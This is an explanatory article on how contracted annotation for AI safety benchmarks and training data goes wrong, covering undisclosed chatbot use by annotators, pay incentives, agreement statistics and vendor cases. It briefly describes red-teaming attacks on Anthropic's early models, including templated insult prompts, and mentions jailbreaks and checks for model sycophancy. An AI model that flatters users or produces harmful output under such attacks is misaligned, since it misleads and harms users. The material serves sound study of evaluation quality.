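# Safety datasets built by contractors: how outsourced labeling fails and which checks catch it

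## How safety data is bought, written and labeled

A safety dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to train an AI model to behave safely, or to test whether it does. A benchmark is a test set with a scoring rule. For instance, a refusal benchmark contains requests that a model should decline, and the score is the share it declines. People have to write those requests and decide which responses are acceptable. AI developers and benchmark makers buy much of this work from vendors, companies that recruit and manage annotators and sell the resulting data. An annotator is someone who writes, answers or grades items for pay. An item is one unit of the dataset, such as a test prompt with its reference answer. A label is an annotator's judgment of an item or a response, such as "safe", "refusal" or "A is better".

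### From specification to accepted batch

A benchmark might measure whether chatbots will help someone stalk a former partner. Its maker first writes a specification covering which requests belong, how many of them should look innocent, which languages to use, and what a good response would contain. The vendor then turns the specification into working instructions, which can be very detailed. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly made by the vendor Surge AI, that listed the sites gig workers should use or avoid while helping to improve Anthropic's model Claude. The spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed this out.

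Next the vendor recruits workers. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of them for a feature in The Verge, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One, under the pseudonym Katya, joined the vendor Mercor after a video interview with an AI named Melvin. She signed a contract that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. On her first project, several hundred people were writing questions that a chatbot user might ask. For each question they wrote an ideal answer and then a long list of criteria for judging answers, called a rubric. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

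Katya could not have said whether any of this was safety data, because managers spoke only of "the client" and never explained the purpose of the project. Dzieza reports that workers who found out the client's name had signed contracts that forbade them to tell anyone, including their coworkers.

If a reviewer approves the stalking prompt, the vendor puts it into a batch with several hundred others. The buyer typically reads a sample, looks for duplicates and formatting errors, and accepts the batch or sends it back. The prompt reaches the buyer as one row in a file, along with a reference answer, a harm category and perhaps a number identifying the annotator.

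### What contractors supply

Test prompts are the most obvious product. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences up to 2024 that introduced language-model benchmarks. Of these, 43.3% included new handmade items and 31.2% included items generated by a language model. MLCommons, an industry consortium, bought prompts from outside suppliers for its AILuminate safety benchmark. A bad prompt distorts a score by testing the wrong thing. If 50 of the 500 requests in a refusal benchmark are harmless but labeled "harmful", a sensible model that answers those 50 loses ten percentage points, while a model that refuses everything loses none.

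Contractors also write reference answers, which a scorer compares with the model's answers. A wrong reference answer lowers the score of every model that answers the item correctly. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 32.4% of the articles included a human baseline, the score that people achieve on the same items. Errors in the baseline distort the comparison between the model and people, though they don't change the model's score. If the people rushed or pasted the questions into a chatbot, a higher model score doesn't show that the model beats people who work carefully and unaided.

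Annotators also label model responses, marking each one safe or unsafe or picking the better of two. Their mistakes directly affect the published figure, and when the behavior being measured is rare, mistakes can outnumber the real cases. If a model gives 20 unsafe responses in 1,000, and annotators mislabel one response in twenty in either direction, they will catch 19 of the unsafe responses and wrongly flag 49 of the safe ones, so a true rate of 2% is reported as 6.8%. Developers also use this kind of label in training, where the model learns the annotators' mistakes as preferences and later acts on them when it is tested on benchmarks.

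The last and least visible product is the set of human labels used to check an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' responses. Many benchmarks now leave the grading to such a judge. The labels don't appear on the leaderboard, but they are the reason to trust its scores. If they are wrong, the benchmark maker may choose the worse of two judges, or adjust a good one until it repeats the annotators' errors, and that judge will then grade every response from every model.

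*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses a variant of this arrangement in which five language models supply the reference labels and people check a sample of 80 items in each language. The human and model labels agree on 81.6% of items on average. The agreement rate alone can't establish whether the nearly one in five disagreements came from model errors, human errors or an unclear rule, so how much they count against the benchmark depends on how careful the people were.

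### Ground truth and construct validity

Ground truth is the answer that a scorer treats as correct. In programming it is easy to establish, because one can run the code. Dzieza attributes the current demand for expert contractors to the lack of any such test in most other work: a financial analysis can't be checked by running it, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what a good one looks like. Safety has the same problem, or a worse one. Whether a response about household chemicals is dangerous depends on a policy and on how someone interprets that policy. The ground truth of a safety benchmark is therefore mostly the judgments of careful people following instructions. If the labelers were careless, or if a machine produced the labels, there is usually no independent record to check the labels against.

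Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark measures the property in its name. Psychologists developed the idea for personality tests, where the trait itself can't be observed. It differs from reliability, which is the tendency to give the same result each time. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but inaccurate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks, which can reproduce their scores consistently while missing part of what they are meant to measure.

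One question in BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is "not answerable". A model might pick the man because it is prejudiced about women or because it reasons badly, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily show bias. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ was closer to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.

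More generally, they found that safety benchmarks with the same declared subject, including refusal benchmarks, often ranked the models differently. They do not attribute this to bad construction, since "refusal" may well cover several distinct properties. Their result on scoring methods is more relevant to contractors. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the shared use of an LLM judge predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. In a regression with both factors, the coefficient was 0.526 for the judge format and slightly below zero for subject. Desai and colleagues did not trace this back to the human labels behind the judges. Still, if the grading method can affect how models rank more than the subject of the test does, the small sets of labels used to validate the judges matter a good deal.

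Bad annotation can make a benchmark less reliable and less valid. Random mistakes add noise to the score, but a buyer can average out much of it by collecting more labels. More labels don't remove the bias caused by a habit that many annotators share. If annotators mark every polite response "safe", for example, the benchmark measures politeness instead of safety.

### Gold questions and Cohen's kappa

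One standard way vendors check quality during the work is to mix in gold questions, which are items with known answers that annotators cannot tell apart from the ordinary ones. Annotators who miss too many lose access to the project or have to retrain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists gold examples and attention checks as the usual quality control for crowd work, and calibration sessions and peer review for experts. Gold questions suit labeling better than writing, because an original test prompt has no known answer. They also require items whose right answer is beyond dispute, and those items tend to be easy.

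The other way is to give the same items to two or more annotators and see how often their labels match. This is inter-annotator agreement. The raw percentage flatters people who label a lopsided set, because two annotators who both write "safe" nearly every time will agree nearly every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator kept their own proportions of "safe" and "unsafe" but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

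Suppose two annotators label 100 responses. Both say "safe" on 85 and both say "unsafe" on 5. They disagree on the other 10, with each annotator saying "unsafe" on five. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each says "safe" 90 times, so they would agree by chance on "safe" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and on "unsafe" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement (pₑ) is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If the 90 matching labels had been 45 "safe" and 45 "unsafe", with the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

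Careful annotators can still produce a middling kappa. When Bean and colleagues had experts review 46 papers twice, a statistic closely related to Cohen's kappa averaged 0.524, even though the reviewers were researchers working in their own field with a detailed codebook. Annotators can also get a high kappa without being careful, because the formula corrects for chance agreement but not for agreement between two people who copied from the same source.

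### The vendors, the workers and the pay

Writing and labeling AI training data is a large business as of late 2026. Investors valued Surge AI at $25 billion in 2025 and Turing, a smaller competitor, at $2.2 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruiting platform, reached a valuation of $10 billion in 2025. In July 2026 it was seeking $500 million at a $20 billion valuation, according to Nieva's *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* (2026). Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Scale AI, one of the firms whose workers wrote and rated answers for the first generation of chatbots, claims a pool of more than 700,000 people with degrees.

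That last boast is now typical of vendors, which used to sell the time of general crowdworkers and now advertise lawyers, physicists and management consultants. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes recruiters offering up to $400 an hour to attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. Experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

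Advertised rates are a poor guide to what most annotators earn. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, which the attorney would earn in twenty minutes, so most of them must be working short days or earning far less per hour than the attorney. Katya's third project was harder than her first but paid eight dollars an hour less. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 lower-paid data workers in the United States, found a median wage of $15 an hour, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey is small, and a union helped to run it. A single dataset can easily contain work from both the higher-paid and lower-paid markets. The way vendors calculate pay also matters, because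 a rate per task rewards speed.

AI developers publish little about these workers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has one paragraph on them, which says they come through "data work platforms" and do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke the model into bad behavior. Anthropic does not name the platforms there or say how many workers there are, and it keeps its standards for their treatment in its procurement contracts. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says in two sentences that OpenAI and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, some of it with experienced professionals. California now has a law on training-data transparency, but both companies' first filings gave only general descriptions, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Developers Avoid Details in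 Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

Contractors do not write all safety data. OpenAI used conversations modeled on difficult cases from its production data for one set of safety tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For another set, it had attacker models generate jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusal training. Google gives its manual red teaming, or adversarial testing, to specialist teams outside the group that develops the model, according to its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*. Outsiders cannot tell from documents like these how much of a given safety score depends on contracted labor.

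### Three failures that the finished file hides

*Beyond English and Evasion* (2026), which introduces a Chinese safety benchmark, makes a good case for paying people: when similar models generate the training data, write the benchmarks and grade the answers, human labels are the one independent check on the rest. This holds only if people did the work themselves, followed the instructions and worked separately.

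Annotators may secretly use a language model for work that the buyer believes a person did unaided. They may also work toward what gets them paid instead of following the instructions, and submit whatever will pass review soonest. They may also fail to keep work separate, by sharing answers with each other, running several accounts, or carrying test items from one project into another.

None of this necessarily shows in the delivered data. Prompts written by a chatbot are grammatical and on topic, often more so than those written by a tired person. A "safe" label looks the same whether the annotator read the response for two minutes or two seconds. Copied answers look like consensus and raise the agreement statistics that a buyer would check for reassurance. Credentials are a limited safeguard, because a vendor checks a lawyer's degree at recruitment, and the degree doesn't show whether the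 lawyer, someone else or a chatbot wrote a particular item.

Secrecy makes matters worse. Annotators do not know who the buyer is, and the buyer may have only an ID number for each annotator. The vendor holds the login records, the timings and any data from monitoring software, but it also has a financial interest in selling the batch. *TRUST* (2026) uses the term "verification gap" for customers' inability to assess the quality of annotation before they buy it. The paper promotes its own marketplace as the remedy, but the gap is real. To close it, a buyer has to obtain the vendor's records of how the work was done or pay other people to redo some of it.

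## Annotators who use language models to do the work

An annotator who has to write twenty test prompts or justify twenty ratings can paste the instructions into a chatbot and submit the output. If the buyer doesn't know, this is undisclosed use of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, researchers began measuring how often this happens. Nearly all their data come from crowdwork platforms, where people sign up for small paid tasks, rather than from the vendors that supply AI companies.

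### Counts from classifiers

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar each to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They chose this task because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot, and because its original purpose required human-written text. The task came from a 2019 study, so they also had summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. A script on the page recorded every keystroke and paste. Off-the-shelf detectors did badly on this kind of text. GPTZero, one of the best known, recognized only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. So they trained their own classifier on the old human summaries and 320 new ChatGPT ones, and it was right 99% of the time in tests.

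The classifier marked 21 of the workers' 46 distinct summaries (46%) as synthetic at a probability cutoff of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a cutoff of 98%. Later papers quote this range as "33 to 46%". Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 20% to 45% for the lower figure and from 31% to 61% for the higher one. The keystroke records provide limited support for the classifier. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier marked all five as human-written at the 98% cutoff.

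About a month later, the same group ran the task on Prolific with 161 workers. Their follow-up paper, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated the rate of LLM use at 33.3%, 35.2% or 35.4%, depending on how the classifier's probabilities were converted into a rate. In a second round with new workers, the estimate was 27.6% for those who worked without restrictions, so "about 30%" is a fair summary of both rounds. The second round also tested ways to prevent LLM use, which at best cut it by nearly half.

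A classifier like this requires old human answers to the same task, which few buyers have. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, tried a simpler method, asking language models whether each answer in seven surveys was AI-written. Four of the surveys dated from 2021, so any answer flagged there was presumably a false alarm. GPT-3.5 flagged an average of 6% of the answers in the 2021 surveys and 31% in the three from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4, the stronger model, flagged 42% and 54%.

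A rough correction brings those figures closer together. Suppose a detector flags a share *o* of the new answers and a share *f* of human ones, and never misses a synthetic answer. The true synthetic share is (*o* − *f*) / (1 − *f*), which comes to 26% for GPT-3.5 and 20% for GPT-4. If the detector misses some synthetic answers, the true share is higher. The correction also assumes that the false-alarm rate stays the same from one survey to the next, which is doubtful, since GPT-3.5's rate ranged from 1% to 14% within the 2021 surveys alone. The researchers' other method compared each answer with a set of LLM answers they had generated in advance. At its strictest setting, it flagged only 2% to 3% of the newer answers.

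### Counts from asking people

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked research participants on a popular platform whether they had ever used LLMs to help them answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they had. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, identifies the platform as Prolific and puts the sample at about 800 people. The researchers promised participants that admitting LLM use wouldn't affect their eligibility for future studies. About a quarter said they sometimes used an LLM for help with writing, and fewer than one in ten did so very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, and many said they turned to AI when the instructions were unclear. The 34% includes everyone who had ever used an LLM this way, so by their own account, the share of answers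 that an LLM helped to write must be lower.

Workers may also hide their use of language models. In the second round of the Prolific experiment, the researchers had near-certain signs of LLM use for 31 workers, such as pasted text that included words from ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 admitted it.

Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, surveyed workers on three platforms at two points in time about their use of generative AI. Reported use did not change over time, but it was much higher on Mechanical Turk than on Clickworker or Prolific.

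In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy with about 50 people on each of two platforms for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They flagged respondents who copied survey text out and pasted outside text in, who pasted at least once per open-ended question, or who admitted to using an LLM. They flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific, none of whom admitted to using an LLM, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

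In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed the people who commission the work. Of the 155 researchers who answered, 100 had collected free-text responses through crowdsourcing, and 44 of those had observed LLM use in their data. Among researchers with more than five years of such experience, 60% had observed it. Six of the 44 kept the suspect responses in their datasets without special treatment. Nine of the 155 reported using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

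### Why the figures don't add up to a rate

These numbers have different denominators. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated a share of summaries, Zhang, Xu and Alvero a share of people who had ever used an LLM for this purpose, and Velutharambath and colleagues a share of researchers who had noticed LLM use. The last number is the least informative about annotators, because a researcher who caught one worker in thirty studies counts the same as one who lost half a dataset, and a researcher who never checked counts as not having noticed any. People who regard LLM use as a problem were also more likely to take part in that study.

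The Prolific figures of a third in 2023 and 8% in 2025 do not establish a decline, because the tasks and detection methods differed. Workers have more reason to use a chatbot for condensing a medical abstract, which it does well, than for giving an opinion about drones, which takes only a sentence. Detection rules based on pasting also miss anyone who photographs the question and retypes the answer.

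Comparisons between platforms are more reliable when the task stays the same. In 2023, Mechanical Turk and Prolific had similar rates on the medical summaries, at 33–46% and 33–35%. In 2025, their rates on the drone survey differed by a factor of ten. The samples are small, but a buyer can't take a rate from one pool of workers and apply it to another. None of these studies included vendors' contractors, who are better vetted, often better paid and in some cases under surveillance.

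### Labeling tasks

Much of what contractors supply for safety datasets is labels, and there is no settled estimate of how often annotators use language models to produce them. An "unsafe" label is a single click, with no writing style for a classifier to recognize. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that detectors needing text are unsuitable for multiple-choice labeling.

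The figures for writing tasks can't stand in for figures on labeling, because the incentives to use a chatbot differ. A chatbot can save a writer ten minutes but may save a labeler no time, since pasting a response into it and reading the verdict takes longer than guessing. However, an annotator who must decide which of two long answers about drug interactions is safer has good reason to want help. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* predicted that workers would soon use LLMs on multiple-choice questions if they weren't already, but its experiments covered only summaries.

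Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question to check that people had read a paragraph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when the researchers tested them, but only 67.4% of the suspected LLM users did, compared with 90.9% of the other respondents. The most likely explanation, which Xu and Malkin also suggest, is that some of the suspected users had a chatbot write their sentences but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention. The suspected users also differed from the rest on six of nine multiple-choice questions about opinions and experience, but it is unclear whether a model's leanings or careless clicking caused this. If annotators on a safety project behave this way, a buyer who finds AI-written justifications should also distrust the labels next to them, even though an AI may not have chosen those labels.

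Browser agents, which operate web pages on a user's behalf, may make the difference between text and labels less important because they tick boxes as easily as they fill in text. Xu and Malkin saw no sign of these agents in their 2025 survey responses. In February 2026, they tested three agents on the survey with the simplest possible prompt. Perplexity's agent finished it in all ten attempts and Claude's in five. Google's Gemini never finished it, because it detected from the consent form that the researchers wanted human answers. These were early products, and a determined annotator could write a more persuasive prompt.

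### Dismissals from OpenAI projects

The best evidence on vendors' contractors is journalism. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a September article for the technology site 404 Media, that companies supplying OpenAI had dismissed multiple contractors for using AI in their work. Some of OpenAI's contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT and rate the responses. On one such project they check, among other things, that the model isn't too sycophantic (too quick to flatter users or agree with them), so at least part of this work produces safety data.

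Cox spoke to three people who worked on various OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which put the number of contractors on such projects at more than ten thousand. Another document was for reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work. It banned them from using AI themselves, even Grammarly or machine translation, and from relying on GPTZero or any other AI detector, because detectors were considered unreliable. Reviewers instead had to judge by the overall pattern, including repeated words, too many em dashes and suspiciously fast work. They were also instructed, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI." Contractors often post examples in Slack advice channels to ask whether they are AI, and one of Cox's sources said the answer is usually yes.

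One contractor admitted to using AI, saying "I just needed a little boost and turned to AI to help me," and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that the company's contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects", that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes an expert from a project after confirming that they used AI to complete a task.

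The report shows that annotators use language models on commercial projects for a leading AI developer despite a ban, and that vendors catch some of them, but it doesn't show how common this is. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", which could mean 1% or 20%. Even an exact count of dismissals would not give the true rate, since it would leave out everyone the reviewers missed and include anyone they wrongly accused.

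### What changes in the data

Xu and Malkin asked their participants whom they would have dinner with if they could choose anyone. Of the 46 suspected LLM users, 16 chose a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Of the other 153 participants, one chose a scientist. Many of the rest named a close friend or a relative who had died.

The more serious questions produced a similar pattern. When the survey asked how drone operators should handle people's data, the suspected LLM answers were longer and covered a median of four themes, compared with one for the others. They were also more similar in meaning, averaging 0.535 on a scale with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.347 for the human answers. Demands that operators delete the data appeared nearly three times as often in the human answers. The synthetic medical summaries on Prolific were also more uniform, with a homogeneity score of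 45.6%, compared with 27.1% for the human ones.

A single AI-written answer can therefore look more thorough than a human one while the collection becomes narrower. Prompts for a refusal benchmark would probably narrow in the same way. If fifty annotators asked a chatbot for requests from someone who wants to stalk a former partner, many of the results would share a plot and a tone, and the benchmark would test fewer situations than its item count suggests. This is an inference from research on surveys and summaries, none of which tested safety prompts.

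Uniform answers do the most harm when the buyer wants rare or unpleasant material. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared LLM-generated answers with human answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT. The LLM answers were more homogeneous and more positive, particularly when they described social groups. The human answers contained more concrete and emotional language and, according to Zulkey, more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A company building a test for hateful speech needs that material. Participants who were new to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to say that they had used AI for help with writing, so a dataset is more likely to lack their own words.

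Labels can also shift toward a model's answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruiting 350 annotators (another version of the paper counts 410) to label quotations from recorded community conversations. The main set held 200 quotations from discussions in New York about health and COVID vaccination. Five annotators read each quotation and decided which of 20 themes applied, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a line of text, as the same line with a note that it came from AI, or as options already highlighted.

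Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked, compared with 81% to 87% when they saw suggestions, depending on the presentation. The share of GPT-4's picks that all five annotators chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the options were already highlighted. Unaided annotators applied one theme, that people based their vaccine decisions on data, to four quotations, while those who saw the suggestions as text applied it to 19. The suggestions would therefore change an analyst's conclusion about whether this motive was rare or common.

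Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a theme or adds a wrong one. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. The score for Llama, an open model from Meta, likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Validating an LLM judge against human labels carries the same risk. If the annotators consulted a model, the judge may agree with them because it resembles that model, and agreement among the annotators will rise too.

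The annotators in this experiment saw the suggestions openly, and everyone in a group saw the same ones. Annotators who use LLMs in secret choose their own chatbots and prompts, which might make their mistakes more varied. The difference might be small, though, because different models tend to give similar answers. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, compared with 0.44 against the human majority.

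GPT-4's suggestions did not speed up the work on average. Annotators took 54 seconds per quotation without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, partly because the assisted groups had an extra question to answer. The assisted annotators felt more confident, though. The groups did not differ significantly on the gold questions that the researchers had mixed in, so a buyer who relied on such questions would not have noticed the shift.

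### When a model's help does no harm

The task was subjective, and the unaided annotators had low to moderate agreement with one another, so none of this shows that GPT-4 was wrong about the New York conversations.

Many datasets would arguably be better if annotators used LLMs more. In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported that ChatGPT outperformed crowdworkers at annotating text, a result that Veselovsky and colleagues themselves cite. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared LLMs with 165 crowdworkers on annotation tasks from 14 published papers. Each crowdworker labeled 20 texts, half from those on which LLMs agreed most and half from those on which they agreed least. Agreement between LLMs and human coders closely followed agreement among the coders, while crowdworkers agreed with the coders less throughout. On tasks like these, an annotator who secretly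 uses a model may well submit better labels than one who works honestly but in a hurry.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Skywork AI, tested a combination of human and LLM labeling. The company was building reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. These models learn from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, and Skywork had a large pool of pairs, many with unreliable labels. In one comparison, LLMs filtered the pairs, and the resulting reward model improved by an average of 0.1 points across several benchmarks, which may be noise. With human curation, the gain was 2.3 points. When the LLMs were given similar human-labeled examples to follow, the result was 0.9 points better than with the LLMs alone.

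A second comparison varied the information and tools available to the human annotators. The starting model scored 71.0. Annotators raised the score to 71.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and to 72.1 when they also had LLM-written notes on the type of task and what a good response should contain. Under the full protocol, which also let them use search engines and LLM assistants, the score reached 74.2. The same annotators labeled a different subset of the data under each condition, and the subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is distinguishable from zero but the 0.4-point gain from unaided work is not.

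This is good evidence that people with tools can curate better training data than people without tools or LLMs alone. It is weaker evidence that LLM help itself improves the data, because the protocol also included web search and detailed guidelines, and because the researchers measured the reward models' performance rather than the accuracy of the labels. The conditions also differed from those of undisclosed use. Annotators had to look up factual claims with a search engine and check code by having an LLM run it. They remained responsible for the final judgment, and the rules strictly prohibited relying entirely on LLMs.

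Help from a language model is most clearly useful when an item has an answer that someone can check. If an annotator writes a reference answer about the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller, the buyer cares whether the figure is right, so a model can suggest where to look without doing harm, provided the annotator then looks. Other items are meant to record what people think, such as whether a reply to a grieving user is condescending or which of two refusals is less preachy. For these items, the annotator has no source to check, and a model's prediction of how people would react is not a record of their reactions, even if it is usually accurate.

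The synthetic medical summaries were better by the researchers' measure, keeping 40.1% of the essential keywords from the abstracts, while the human ones kept 31.2%. But the task was originally designed to study how information gets lost when people pass it on, and the synthetic summaries were worse data for that purpose.

Velutharambath and colleagues asked 120 researchers who commission crowdwork when LLM use is acceptable. Fourteen said never, and 61 described situations in which some help might be acceptable, such as polishing grammar or answering factual questions. Even polishing is a risk when the buyer cares about the wording, as with prompts that should sound like real users.

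LLM help can do harm even when the answers can be checked. A correct answer from a chatbot still spoils a human baseline, and labels for validating an LLM judge have to be independent of other models even on factual items. When annotators hide their LLM use, the buyer also loses the main advantage of the Skywork arrangement, which is knowing what the annotators did and being able to set rules for it. A buyer who is content with a model's unverified answer can get one directly from the model for far less than an expert's hourly rate.

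## How pay rules shape the data

Annotators can save time by pasting the instructions into a chatbot, skimming, guessing or recycling old prompts. The pay rule, which is what an annotator has to do before the vendor pays, determines whether the saved time is worth money. Even annotators who never use a chatbot can deliver poor data if the pay rule rewards something different from what the instructions require.

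### Piece rates

Under a piece rate, annotators receive a fixed sum per task, so they earn more per hour by working faster. Suppose a vendor pays $2 for writing a test prompt and rating the model's response. An annotator who works carefully takes ten minutes and earns $12 an hour. The easiest shortcut is to use a chatbot, which cuts the task to two minutes and raises the annotator's pay to $60 an hour.

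The cheater risks losing the account. If the vendor has a 1% chance of noticing the shortcut on each task, a cheater will complete 100 tasks on average before getting caught. That takes about 3.3 hours and pays $200, while honest work over the same period pays $40. Cheating therefore pays if the future value of the account is below $160. In general, the gain from cheating is

(*w* / *p*) × (1 − *s*)

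where *w* is the pay per task, *p* is the chance of detection per task, and *s* is the time the shortcut takes as a share of the honest time. If the vendor raises the chance of detection from 1% to 5%, the gain falls from $160 to $32.

An account is worth less than the annotator's future earnings from it, because a banned annotator can find other work. If the next-best job pays $10 an hour, the account is worth only $2 for each hour left on the project, and cheating is profitable unless at least 80 hours remain. An annotator who expects the project to close within two weeks therefore has a financial reason to cheat.

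Doubling the piece rate to $4 doubles the gain from cheating to $320, but it also raises the value of the account from $2 to $14 per remaining hour. Annotators therefore earn more by being honest as long as at least about 23 hours of work remain. Higher pay can thus make annotators more honest without more frequent checks, provided the vendor dismisses the people it catches.

This assumes an annotator who cares only about money, but many people don't like to cheat. The detection rate would also depend on the annotator's behavior. Reviewers look for suspiciously fast work as one sign of cheating, so a sensible cheater would slow down and gain less.

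### Repeated attacks on Anthropic's early models

An early safety project shows how a piece rate can affect test prompts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers to provoke its models into harmful responses. The 307 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, whether or not the attacks succeeded, and could then do more sets if they wanted.

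Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks. About 80% came from roughly 50 people, an average of more than 600 each. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for X starting with the letter Y. By changing X and Y, they could produce a new attack in seconds without considering whether it was useful. The researchers attribute such strategies to the incentive on Mechanical Turk to complete more tasks in less time. They don't report how many attacks were templated.

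The main experiment compared how well different kinds of safety training resisted attack, and its conclusions held despite the concentration when the researchers controlled for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill. But workers also picked the more harmful of two responses after each turn, and Anthropic used some of those choices to train a model that scores harmlessness. The statistical controls don't show whether repetitive attacks made that model worse. A benchmark built from the same attacks would also have covered fewer situations than its size suggested, much like a set of prompts that annotators had all requested from one chatbot.

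### The "Bulba Experts" program

In the worked example, a vendor that catches almost nobody makes cheating very profitable. Scale AI reportedly came close to this in "Bulba Experts", a program in which its contractors helped train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes an investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained internal documents from the program. According to Inc., contributors flooded the program with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents described the spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes."

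Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid because there were too many to catch, and that some whom Scale caught returned using a VPN. One former manager, who reviewed and approved the work, recalled that another team had "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group. Clients sometimes required contributors to have certain degrees, but the manager said nobody verified the degrees. Scale's countermeasures were crude. Memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Kenya and Venezuela, and supervisors were advised to screen submissions with ZeroGPT, an AI detector.

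A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. Both accounts could be partly true, since spam can overwhelm a vendor's reviewers without reaching the client. The details Landymore relays cover what contributors submitted and were paid for, but not how much of it Google received. The program produced general training data rather than safety data. The account also doesn't specify the pay rule, so it can't show that a piece rate caused the spam.

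### Hourly pay and timers

Hourly pay removes the reason to rush but gives annotators a reason to stretch the work. Someone who finishes a ten-minute task can leave the page open for another twenty. Vendors limit this by setting a target time for each task. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America, more than half of the workers with target times felt the times were often too short for accurate work, though the survey didn't measure their accuracy.

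Contractors who worked on Google's chatbot Bard told Fortune (2023) that an automated system flagged them for taking too long. Google disputed this and said the contracting company, Appen, was responsible for performance reviews.

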